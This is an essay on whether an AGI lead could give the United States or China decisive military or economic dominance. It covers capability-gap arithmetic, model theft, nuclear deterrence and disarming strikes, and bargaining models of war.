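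Cyber-attacks require little manufacturing. An AI that finds a flaw in a power grid's software can write the code to exploit it, and the attacker can copy that code at almost no cost. If a lead in AI became usable force within weeks rather than years, it would probably do so first through cyber-attacks. But an attacker who wanted to govern a country, and not just switch off its electricity, would still need some way to enforce obedience on the ground.

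Every link between an AI lead and a decisive advantage can fail, so the result of getting AGI first is uncertain, and a country could even end up worse off. It might frighten its allies into leaving, or lose so many jobs at home that its government had little attention left for foreign affairs. *Superpowers and AGI*, an August 2026 report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI emerges, rather than assuming that dominance follows automatically.

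### What a lead in months is worth

Advocates of racing to build AGI often say that even a lead of a few months could be decisive. The following calculation illustrates why, but it is not a forecast. Suppose the follower is always L months behind the leader, and AI capability doubles every T months for both. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(L/T). The table gives that factor for three leads and three speeds of progress.

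| Follower trails by | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 4 | 64 |
| 9 months | 1.7 | 8 | 512 |

A six-month lead makes the leader 40 per cent more capable than the follower if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster, which is why the argument for a decisive advantage relies so heavily on an intelligence explosion.

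In this calculation, the advantage disappears if progress levels off, because the follower reaches the same plateau six months after the leader and the factor falls back to one. So the leader has about six months to turn better AI into a position that the follower can't undo. Whether that is enough depends on how long it takes to turn AI into power. A six-month lead could be very valuable to a state whose weapon is software, but would matter much less to one that needed a new fleet.

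The factor in the table is also not a ratio of military strength. It is not even obvious what "twice as capable" means. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rates AI models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If the follower solves half of its tasks, its odds are one to one, so a leader 400 points ahead has odds of ten to one and solves 91 per cent. If the follower already solves 91 per cent, a leader 400 points ahead solves 99 per cent. The odds ratio is ten in both cases, but the practical difference is much smaller in the second.

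Military force also depends on more than AI capability. Suppose a new aircraft takes ten years to go from first idea to working squadron, and three of those years go on research and design. An AI that did the research and design instantly would save three years, and making the AI a hundred times better would save nothing more. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how "a marginal advantage on a frontier model" becomes military domination, and lists manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics among the factors that the race argument leaves out. He has a point, but it is weaker against a lead of 64 than against one of 1.4, because a large enough lead in AI might help a country get around shortages elsewhere, for instance by finding substitutes for a scarce mineral.

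### Outgrowing everyone else

A leader who could not win within a few months might still become dominant by growing faster than everyone else for years. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) works out when this could happen. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a condition in which an early lead reinforces itself until the follower can't realistically do anything in time to restore the balance.

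An intelligence explosion could produce this condition, but Sytsma finds that one isn't necessary. Using AI throughout an economy generates experience and data that improve the AI, which makes it worth using more widely. The extra income pays for more chips and data centres, which allow more use. These loops can widen the gap even while knowledge leaks to the follower.

Sytsma models two competing blocs and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, AI use and hardware. He runs thousands of simulations across wide ranges of assumptions. In some, diffusion and slow investment erode the lead. In others, a modest lead grows into extreme dominance, with a hundredfold gap in income marking the most severe cases. A follower does much better if it acts while the gap is small. It can sometimes delay or prevent dominance that comes from accumulation, but it usually can't stop dominance that comes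 from an intelligence explosion once that is under way.

These simulations show that runaway growth is possible under a range of assumptions, but they don't show how likely it is. The main version of the model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, that the systems work reliably, and that nobody loses control of them. Sytsma reports that dominance can still occur without perfect substitution. He also distinguishes the capacity to dominate from the intention to do so.

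If a country that produces a quarter of the world's output, about the American share, grew at 30 per cent a year while the rest of the world grew at 3 per cent, it would match everyone else's combined output in a little under five years. It would produce ten times as much as all of them in about fifteen. At 10 per cent a year, reaching those levels would take about seventeen years and more than fifty. No large country has kept up even 15 per cent for a decade, so the faster case depends on AI making unprecedented growth possible.

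Over that long a period, the leader earns money by selling AI abroad, but those sales also speed up its customers' growth. If it kept the technology to itself, it would lose that income and buyers would turn to the next-best supplier. Rivals would also have years to see what was coming.

If outgrowth succeeded, it would probably lead to hegemony sooner than to conquest. A state with ten times the output of the rest of the world wouldn't need to threaten anyone with invasion. It could offer protection, medicines and income on terms too good for any government to refuse, and other states might sign up one at a time, as the Greek cities chose to pay Athens instead of building ships.

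### Can rivals keep up, or hold out?

Most doubts about a decisive advantage rest on the claim that the leader won't get far enough ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum draw on work by Brundage and Werner, who argue that adding computing power and data brings diminishing returns. That makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. Followers can also use distillation, training their own models on a better model's answers. According to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Daniel Remler and Ben Hayum see unauthorised distillation of American models as one way Chinese developers get around their shortage of chips.

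A leader can limit how much rivals gain from distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. A company that kept its best system in-house would give rivals no outputs from it to train on, though it would lose the revenue from selling access. Rivals also need chips to run the models they copy. If AI began to improve itself quickly, the models they copied would already be out of date.

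Espionage gets around some of these limits, because a spy can steal a model the company has never released. The finished model is a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file can run the model. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level protects against the best-resourced state attackers. In 2025 experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and the philosophers thought a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to raise them to four or five. They conclude that no one is likely to gain a huge lead as long as states can steal weights.

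This conclusion is too strong if progress is fast, because a thief gets the model only as it was on the day of the theft. If capability doubles every month, a model stolen three months ago is an eighth as capable as the leader's current one, so the thief would have to keep stealing. If capability doubles only once a year, one theft could wipe out most of the lead. Theft therefore helps followers most when progress is slow, which is when they need the help least. Even with the same model, a country with a fifth of the leader's computing power could run only about a fifth as many copies. AI may also improve defences against theft, but nobody yet knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

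Even if a leader stopped all copying, slow production would remain an obstacle. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier technologies with many uses and think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. Analysts at JPMorganChase, by contrast, think the gap between a technical milestone and its geopolitical effects is closing faster than governments and companies are prepared for. Both views could be right, since new software can change a rivalry in weeks, while building a drone fleet takes years.

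Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a lead in AI would be enough for dominance, even if the leader keeps it. They imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. Advocates of a race seem to assume that, at some level, AI can dominate anyone whose AI is even one level weaker. But a rival one level behind might be able to defend itself well, and dominance might instead require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15.

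This is plausible for most kinds of warfare, because a defender only has to make an attacker's losses outweigh its gains from conquest. But it is less convincing where an attacker needs just one success. Suppose the leader's AI finds a thousand flaws in a rival's computer networks, and the rival's slightly weaker AI finds and repairs 950 of them. The leader can still exploit the remaining fifty. How much a small lead matters therefore depends on whether the main weapons favour attack, and cyber-attack should again worry a follower most.

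An intelligence explosion would be the natural way to open a gap as wide as level 30 against level 15. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a decisive advantage requires someone to stay in control of the leading AI, and that the faster AI improves, the more likely its makers are to lose control of it. If they did, no state would have the advantage. A fast leader might still keep control through luck or care, but the conditions that would make a short lead decisive are also those in which the leader is least likely to stay in charge.

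Rivals could also try to sabotage the leader's data centres or join forces against it. To have a decisive advantage, the leader needs to be stronger than all the others together, so a follower that can't match it alone might still be safe in a coalition.

### The American lead over China in late 2026

Serious discussion of such an advantage concerns only the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of AI capability, reports that the United States has produced every leading model since 2023. By its measure, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months, in a comparison that runs to about the end of 2025.

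The estimates from 2026 fall within that range. In May, CAISI tested the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model on nine benchmarks in five fields and put it about eight months behind the American leaders. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had been four months behind the best closed ones. Mozilla also reported a four-month gap, specifically for Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap might widen to as much as nine months, partly because of American limits on chip exports and a crackdown on distillation.

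Other analysts express the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) gives 2.7 per cent, from Stanford's annual AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6 per cent, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave around 3 per cent, "the lowest on record", though Caixin had reported a smaller figure in April. These sources can't all be using the same measure, and China Daily is owned by the Chinese state.

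A gap of a few per cent between models' scores can also be a gap of several months. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and its GPT-5.2 scored about 152 in December 2025, so fifteen months of rapid progress added only 11 per cent. On that index, a 3 per cent gap equals about four months of progress, and a 6 per cent gap about eight.

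Even the estimates in months depend on the method. Epoch's four-month gap for open-weight models was also a gap of 8 points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 explains that one reason is that companies release models every few weeks or months, so an American model rarely has exactly the same score as a given Chinese one. A tester has to pick the nearest model above or below it, or fit smooth curves through all the scores. Such comparisons also provide little information about models that companies have built but not released.

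These figures suggest a lead of about four to nine months. If capability doubled once a year, the United States would be ahead by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, which is too little to be decisive. The factor would reach the hundreds only if progress sped up enormously while the lead stayed at several months.

The gap also varies by capability. GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai), reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which AI writes software with little supervision. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release but was behind the American frontier overall. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues more broadly that the two countries aren't converging on the same path to AI leadership, so picturing one finish line and one winner is misleading.

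The United States seems to be furthest ahead in offensive cyber operations, where a lead in AI would turn into force most quickly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was well behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, though better than GLM-5.2. CAISI cautioned that its estimate of Kimi K3's cyber ability was less certain than its estimates for other models, because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

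Computing power is the other large difference. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* put the American share of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, at about 75 per cent in May 2025 and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend 650 billion dollars in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend a little over 53 billion over three years. If AI research came to depend mainly on how many AI researchers a country could run, this difference would matter more than a lead of a few months on a benchmark. But the difference depends partly on policy, and President Trump has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China.

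Companies, rather than the American government, hold the lead in AI. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American firms at the frontier and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones. The government has bought some access through military contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI that had a ceiling of 200 million dollars. Patell and Guest think the government could buy strategically important AI from firms that stay independent, or become more closely involved with them. They add that rival governments may believe the ties are already close, whether or not they are.

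## Whether AI could remove the nuclear barrier to conquest

A country with a large lead in AI might have better weapons and faster growth than everyone else, and still be unable to conquer a rival that could destroy its cities in return. Deudney thinks nuclear weapons have closed the old road to a world state for this reason. He made the argument most clearly in his 2016 interview, and it runs in six steps:

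1. States have usually formed when one group became militarily dominant in an area and subordinated everyone else there.
2. To do this, the group had to defeat the others without being destroyed itself.
3. Nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy that it could never defeat in battle.
4. A weak state with such weapons can therefore deter a much stronger one from trying to conquer it.
5. The large asymmetries of violent power that conquest requires are unlikely to return on Earth.
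6. So no state is likely to unite the planet by conquest.

For Deudney this is a trap, because nuclear weapons make it necessary to leave anarchy and also block the usual way out.

The historical record supports the first four steps fairly well. No one has ever conquered a state that had nuclear weapons, though such states do suffer smaller attacks. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, occupied part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Deterrence seems to protect a state's survival better than it protects all of its territory.

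AI threatens the fifth step, which is a judgement about technology. Deudney himself limited it to "the terrestrial Earth", because a state that filled Earth's orbit with weapons could attack anyone below and would in practice rule the world. He also saw growing signs that submarines can no longer hide in the sea, because of better computing and cheap underwater drones. In 1983 he had argued that the sea's opacity was the only basis for a secure retaliatory force. If he was right both times, the fifth step was already in doubt before anyone considered superintelligence.

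### What a disarming attack would have to do

A would-be conqueror has to overcome its rival's second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described three ways to do this in a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. The attacker could destroy the rival's weapons before they are launched, shoot them down in flight, or stop the rival from ordering a launch.

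To destroy the weapons, the attacker has to find them. Missile silos stay put, but submarines and truck-mounted launchers move. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly have to listen for boats designed to be quiet in a noisy ocean. Nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they have collided with each other. AI could combine faint signals from many kinds of sensors and search satellite pictures of roads and forests much faster than human analysts. But the attacker also has to hit all the weapons at about the same time, since a country that sees half its force destroyed may use the rest.

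Missile defence has less than half an hour to track warheads travelling about twenty times as fast as sound, tell them apart from decoys and intercept them. The United States has 44 interceptors, each with about a 55 per cent chance of a hit, according to Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. If each targeted a different warhead, they would stop about 24. A system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's, could cost 3.5 trillion dollars over twenty years, according to Winter-Levy.

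Disrupting command systems would probably only delay retaliation. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, and some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may contain an order to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system known as Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. An attacker who jammed a rival's communications would therefore still need to destroy the weapons or intercept them.

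### Why 99 per cent is not enough

Suppose a rival has 100 warheads, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of stopping each one, either on the ground or in flight. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of stopping all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of stopping them all, the attacker would need to fail on only about one warhead in 2,000. Against 1,000 warheads, a 99 per cent success rate would let ten through on average.

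The attacker can stop 99 per cent of the warheads by combining two imperfect methods. If a first strike destroys 95 per cent of them and missile defence stops 80 per cent of the rest, only 1 per cent get through. Missile defence therefore matters a great deal in these scenarios, even though it would be hopeless against an intact arsenal.

Real failures would be correlated. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, all of which survive if the attacker doesn't find it. If a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker finds each with probability 0.95, at least one escapes about 40 per cent of the time. A shared weakness, such as a hidden software fault, might also cause a defence to stop either every warhead or none.

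*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the rival, V the value of succeeding, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I the cost of the strike itself. The strike is worthwhile if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Leaving out I, a strike with an even chance of success is worthwhile only if V is greater than D. At π = 0.99, V needs to be only about a hundredth of D, and a ruler who badly wanted to govern the world might then choose to strike.

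But nobody can measure π. Suppose a leader's advisers put it at 0.99, but the leader thinks there is a one in five chance that their whole analysis is wrong and the strike would fail. Then π drops to about 0.79, and the prize has to be worth about a quarter of D, roughly 26 times as much as before. Doubt about the analysis therefore deters much more than the advisers' one per cent risk. The same paper treats the race to AGI differently because it assumes that a state with AGI would leave its rivals no second strike at all, but people disagree about whether that would happen.

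### Fearon's case for deterrence

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, rejects that assumption, arguing that AGI would not make a state much better at taking large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. His chapter, "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

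Fearon objects partly to arguments that let us imagine any ability physics allows, because then we can always imagine a weapon nobody could resist, and no policy makes sense. He asks instead what even a superintelligence could not do. It could not foresee a choice a general makes by tossing a coin in private, and it could not test a disarming strike. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by running it every day, but a first strike needs thousands of steps to go right the first time, against an enemy trying to mislead the attacker.

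The defender also has many countermeasures. It can isolate its command systems more thoroughly from outside networks. It can move missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where submarine hunters cannot reach them. It can respond to a good missile defence with missiles that change course in flight, or with other weapons such as Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is already developing. Lalwani and Winter-Levy also list nets over roads, dummy launchers and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI.

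AI may even help the side that is hiding. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the view of Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, that AI could serve as a "fog of war machine", improving military deception rather than making the battlefield transparent. Geist also argues that combining all the sensor data for a perfect strike may be computationally intractable, however good the computer. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far.

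Governments do react to perceived threats of this kind. Kimball (2026) reports in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already trying to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Fearon expects a state to respond in the same way if AI made its weapons easier to find. He admits that such an arms race would be costly and might be dangerous.

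### Cheaper weapons and slower defenders

Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, agrees that no one has been able to carry out a disarming strike, but he thinks the obstacle has been money. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he compares what each side must spend to counter the other's next weapon. If a missile costs 1 million dollars and the interceptor that stops it costs 10 million, missile defence is a losing strategy. But if AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to 100,000 dollars, while the rival still paid full price for missiles, the country leading in AI could build more interceptors than its rival could build missiles. He thinks AI could cut military costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

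His own figures make that look optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examines, research takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, overheads take 21 or 22 per cent, and manufacturing and launches take the remaining 31 to 51 per cent. If AI made research and overheads free and changed nothing else, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects components to get cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over 100,000 dollars and contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. But much of that price comes from spreading design and testing over a few sales, so a rival could get part of the same saving by ordering in bulk, without AI.

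Decoys also make defence more expensive. Suppose each of the rival's million-dollar missiles carries ten 10,000-dollar decoys that the defence cannot tell from the warhead. The leader then needs eleven interceptors at 100,000 dollars each, or 1.1 million dollars, which is what the missile and its decoys cost. So even a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's price, from 10 million dollars to 100,000, would only bring the leader's costs level with the rival's. The leader's AI would also have to recognise the decoys, and Winter-Levy points out that rivals could stage misleading missile tests to spoil the data it learns from.

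Speed is a more serious problem for Fearon. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that states generally need a very long time to modify their strategic systems and might be unable to keep up if AI made science much faster, but it concludes that constant innovation could probably always preserve some ability to retaliate. Pimpale estimates that a state with a large enough lead would need two to five years to break deterrence. A new class of missile submarine takes longer than that to design and build, but netting and dummy trucks take much less time, provided the defender knows it needs them.

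Winter-Levy notes that a rival could miss a sudden improvement in how well the United States analysed intelligence it already collected. Filling the sea with sensors or the sky with interceptors would be much harder to hide. A secret breakthrough would therefore be of limited use, because it would help the leader find weapons but not stop the ones it missed. Pimpale suggests that a leader might disguise armed satellites as something harmless, such as data centres in orbit, but he concedes that espionage could expose the plan.

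He thinks an attack would be easiest on an ordinary day in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. A state worried about this can keep more submarines on patrol and more launchers on the road. This would make it safer from attack, but it would also wear out its equipment faster and increase the risk of accidents.

The plan Pimpale finds most workable depends on about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. The American government is pursuing a much smaller version, called Golden Dome. Deudney excluded orbit when he argued that conquest was closed, so his argument doesn't cover this case. In *Nuclear One-Worldisms* he writes that states were haunted and attracted by the idea that one of them might dominate spaces such as the oceans and orbit, and end anarchy by building an empire. If AI reopens the path to conquest, it may do so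 by making it affordable to arm space.

### Harm to the attacker's own climate

Nuclear winter is a form of deterrence that does not depend on the victim, because its smoke would ruin the attacker's harvests along with everyone else's. Deudney calls this "Self Assured Destruction" and describes it as retaliation by the planet's natural systems. A lead in AI would not let an attacker disable those systems in advance, as it might disable the victim's weapons.

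The risk of nuclear winter depends on the size of the attack. Most of the soot in these models comes from cities, and silos and launchers are often far from them. Accurate missiles can also carry smaller warheads. Drawing on work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, Pimpale estimates that a precise strike on nuclear forces might kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions. Such a strike would probably burn too little to cause a nuclear winter, though climate modellers disagree about how much soot would rise high enough to linger. The risk of nuclear winter is therefore a good reason not to attack cities, but it would do less to deter a strike on nuclear forces, which is the attack an AI leader would most want to make. It would matter more if the strike failed and the surviving missiles set the attacker's own cities on fire.

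Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, suggest that a weak state could deter attack by threatening to damage the climate. It could hide a nuclear stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate all of it if anyone tried to destroy it. Missile defence could not stop this, because the weapons would not have to be launched. But a remote place has few buildings to burn, so the threat would be weaker than they suppose unless the stockpile were close to a city or a large forest. The government would also be threatening its own people. Goldstein and Salib describe such measures as extraordinarily dangerous.

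### Ways around deterrence without an attack

A leader might not need to fight, because its rival might give in if the leader openly built the means to disarm it. Pimpale mentions this possibility, which would count as conquest because the threat would leave the rival no acceptable alternative. But showing the weapons would give the rival time to work on countermeasures. A rival that believed it had a 10 per cent chance of hitting back could also refuse, knowing that the leader would face that risk too.

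Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match and a nuclear crisis to an auction. The stronger wrestler usually wins, but in the auction the sides bid by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the one that cares more about the outcome can beat a richer opponent. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic weight, yet they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. In the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) find serious flaws in the logic and evidence for the claim that a larger or better arsenal lets a state force nuclear rivals to back down. Nearly all the crises in that debate involved rivals who could still retaliate, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if one side could not.

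Subversion avoids the auction because it gives the victim no clear moment to bid. Fearon says he doesn't know what anyone could do if an AI could control the minds of generals or presidents. He thinks it fanciful that AI could quickly persuade most of a population to adopt its master's view, and expects its propaganda to produce distrust and division instead. But even without mind control, the leader in AI could blackmail officials, pay a faction or help to organise a coup, and the target might never be sure who was responsible. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991 while it had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads, which were no use against economic failure and breakaway republics. But a foreign power can help to bring down a government more easily than it can choose the next one, and the Soviet collapse did not put Moscow under foreign rule or deprive Russia of the weapons.

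A state whose economy had outgrown the rest could easily afford to buy other governments' compliance. This is the gentlest route and perhaps the most likely to work, because a generous offer gives no government a reason to start a nuclear war. But a government that accepts can keep its warheads and walk away if the terms get worse, so the leader's hegemony over the nuclear powers would depend largely on continuing to offer them good terms.

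The roughly 180 countries without nuclear weapons are in a weaker position, and many of them rely on an ally's promise to protect them. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the war did not threaten the survival of the United States. Goldstein and Salib therefore expect that a country with an AGI monopoly could win proxy wars around the world even if every nuclear arsenal stayed intact. The country that lost the AGI race could still defend its own territory, but it could no longer police the globe.

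### What would have to be true, and what a partial breach would mean

For the nuclear barrier to fall completely, all of the following would have to hold:

1. The leader can destroy or intercept nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, however the rival plans to deliver them.
2. The leader can build the means to do this before the rival adopts countermeasures, including cheap ones.
3. The leader's rulers trust an untested plan enough to stake their own cities on it, or the rival fears the plan enough to surrender.
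4. The attack would not ruin the attacker's own climate and harvests.
5. The leader can do the same to every other nuclear-armed state, or frighten the rest into submission after the first.

The last condition gets little attention because most writers consider only the United States and China. Nine states have nuclear weapons, so one that tried to conquer the world would have to overcome the other eight. If it had a 95 per cent chance of success against each, and the outcomes were independent, its chance of succeeding against all eight would be about 66 per cent. Attacking them one at a time would warn the rest, and attacking them all at once would be a much larger operation.

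A very fast intelligence explosion could help with the second condition and perhaps the first. It would help less with the third, since Lalwani doubts that a president would risk everything on an AI system's claim to have found every Chinese weapon. Even after disarming a rival, the leading country would still have to govern it, and the United States lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its opponents.

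A partial breach seems much more likely than a complete one. If AI let a state stop 90 per cent of a rival's 300 warheads, thirty would still land. Many academics think this changes almost nothing, because no goal is worth thirty cities. But American policy has long followed the idea of damage limitation, which treats the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty as very important. On that view, a state that expects to suffer less can make more believable threats in a crisis. Better technology won't settle this disagreement, because it is about what losses leaders would accept.

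*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. With a "strategic monopoly", it would overturn the nuclear balance and leave its rivals at its mercy. A partial breach of the nuclear barrier would lie between the two. The leading state might win a contest over a disputed island or a distant ally, for which a rival would not risk much, but still be unable to march on the rival's capital.

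Such a breach could also make nuclear war more likely without bringing the world closer to a single government. A state that doubted its second strike might let more junior officers launch weapons, or automate the decision. These steps would make retaliation more certain and accidents more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that fear of a first strike could make states quick to launch even if the fear were unjustified. The leader might by then set the terms for most non-nuclear countries, while several frightened nuclear powers remained outside its control.

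## What rival states would do before one of them is dominant

Nuclear powers that feared for their deterrents would probably not wait to see how far ahead the leader got. A state that expects a rival to become dominant has its best chance of stopping the rival, or of getting it to accept an agreement that binds them both, while the two are still roughly equal. So whether the world ends up with a conqueror, a hegemon or a union depends a good deal on what states do before anyone is dominant.

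### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can foresee how a war would end should both prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives two main reasons why rational governments sometimes fight anyway. They may disagree about who would win, because each knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Even if they agree about who would win, they may face a commitment problem, because no authority above them can make a state keep its word once it is strong enough to break it.

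Suppose states A and B are dividing a prize worth 1 in each of five periods, or 5 in all. The winner of a war would get the whole prize from then on, and each side would lose 0.5 by fighting. The odds today are even, so each state could expect 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 = 2 from a war now. Any peaceful division that gives each more than 2 is better for both.

Now suppose that A has a promising AI project, and both sides know that A would win a war with probability 0.9 from the second period on. If B fought in the second period, it would get 0.1 × 4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average, so it would give in to any demand, and A could take the whole prize from then on. The most A can offer B is the whole of the first period's prize, which is worth 1. B would get 2 from fighting now, so it attacks or looks for a less destructive way to stop the project.

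A doesn't want this war either. It would promise B a third of the prize in every later period, which would leave both better off than fighting. But once the second period came, A would have no reason to keep the promise, and B knows this in advance. In Fearon's words, the declining state, here B, "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't think that A is wicked or plans to invade.

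The shift in power need not be large. With these numbers, B prefers war if A's later chance of winning is above 62.5 per cent. In Fearon's own model, which has no last period, B attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war, and δ is how much B values the next period's prize compared with this one's. If the odds are even now, c is 0.5 and δ is 0.9, B attacks if A's chance will rise above about 56 per cent. A lead in AI could therefore cause a war long before it amounted to a decisive strategic advantage.

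However, the damage from a war gives B a reason to wait. In the five-period example, if war did B more than 1.5 in damage, which is 30 per cent of everything at stake, B would wait even though it expected to lose everything later. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme and decided against it.

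The speed of the shift also matters. Powell (2006) argued that the several kinds of commitment problem Fearon described share one basic mechanism. The example suggests that this mechanism is A's power growing faster than A can compensate B for accepting it. Suppose that A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 over the five periods instead of jumping. A can then keep the peace by giving B 0.9 in the first period, 0.7 in the second and 0.4 in the third. B would never do better by fighting. B gets 2 in all, as it would from a war, and A gets 3.

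A ends up just as strong as before, but neither state has to trust the other, because A makes each transfer while B can still insist on it. B gets nothing in the last two periods, so in effect it gives up its independence gradually in exchange for the earlier transfers. Slower progress in AI might therefore prevent a war without preventing dominance.

Fearon's main historical case is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have promised not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had no reason to keep the promise. Fearon thinks this fear helped cause the war by making Berlin much more willing to risk one in a crisis that had other causes. Fear of a rival's AI lead could have the same effect. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced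 chips, more likely to escalate to war.

### When nobody knows who will lead

In the example, both states knew that A would come out ahead. Suppose instead that each has an even chance. They share the first period's prize equally, and from then on one of them gets everything. Racing gives each state 0.5 now and an even chance of 4 or 0 later, for an average total of 2.5. A binding agreement to share equally also gives each state 2.5, but with certainty.

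A state that was indifferent to risk would be equally happy with the race or the agreement, while a cautious state would prefer the agreement. For example, if its satisfaction rose with the square root of its winnings, it would value the race no more than a guaranteed 2. Any risk of disaster makes the race even less attractive. If the race has a 10 per cent chance of destroying the last four periods for both sides, it is worth only 2.3 on average.

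The best argument for union by consent is that states have a selfish reason to accept rules that bind the strongest state while they can't tell which of them that will be. They lose that reason once they can tell.

The calculation also assumes that the states agree about the odds. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each values the race at 2.9, and no division of 5 can give them both that much. Both would prefer an equal share only if they put the risk of disaster above about 17 per cent.

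Overconfidence of this kind has led to war before. Just before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a better army than the Russians realised. Fearon points out that Japan couldn't correct them, because they would have had no reason to believe a mere announcement, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

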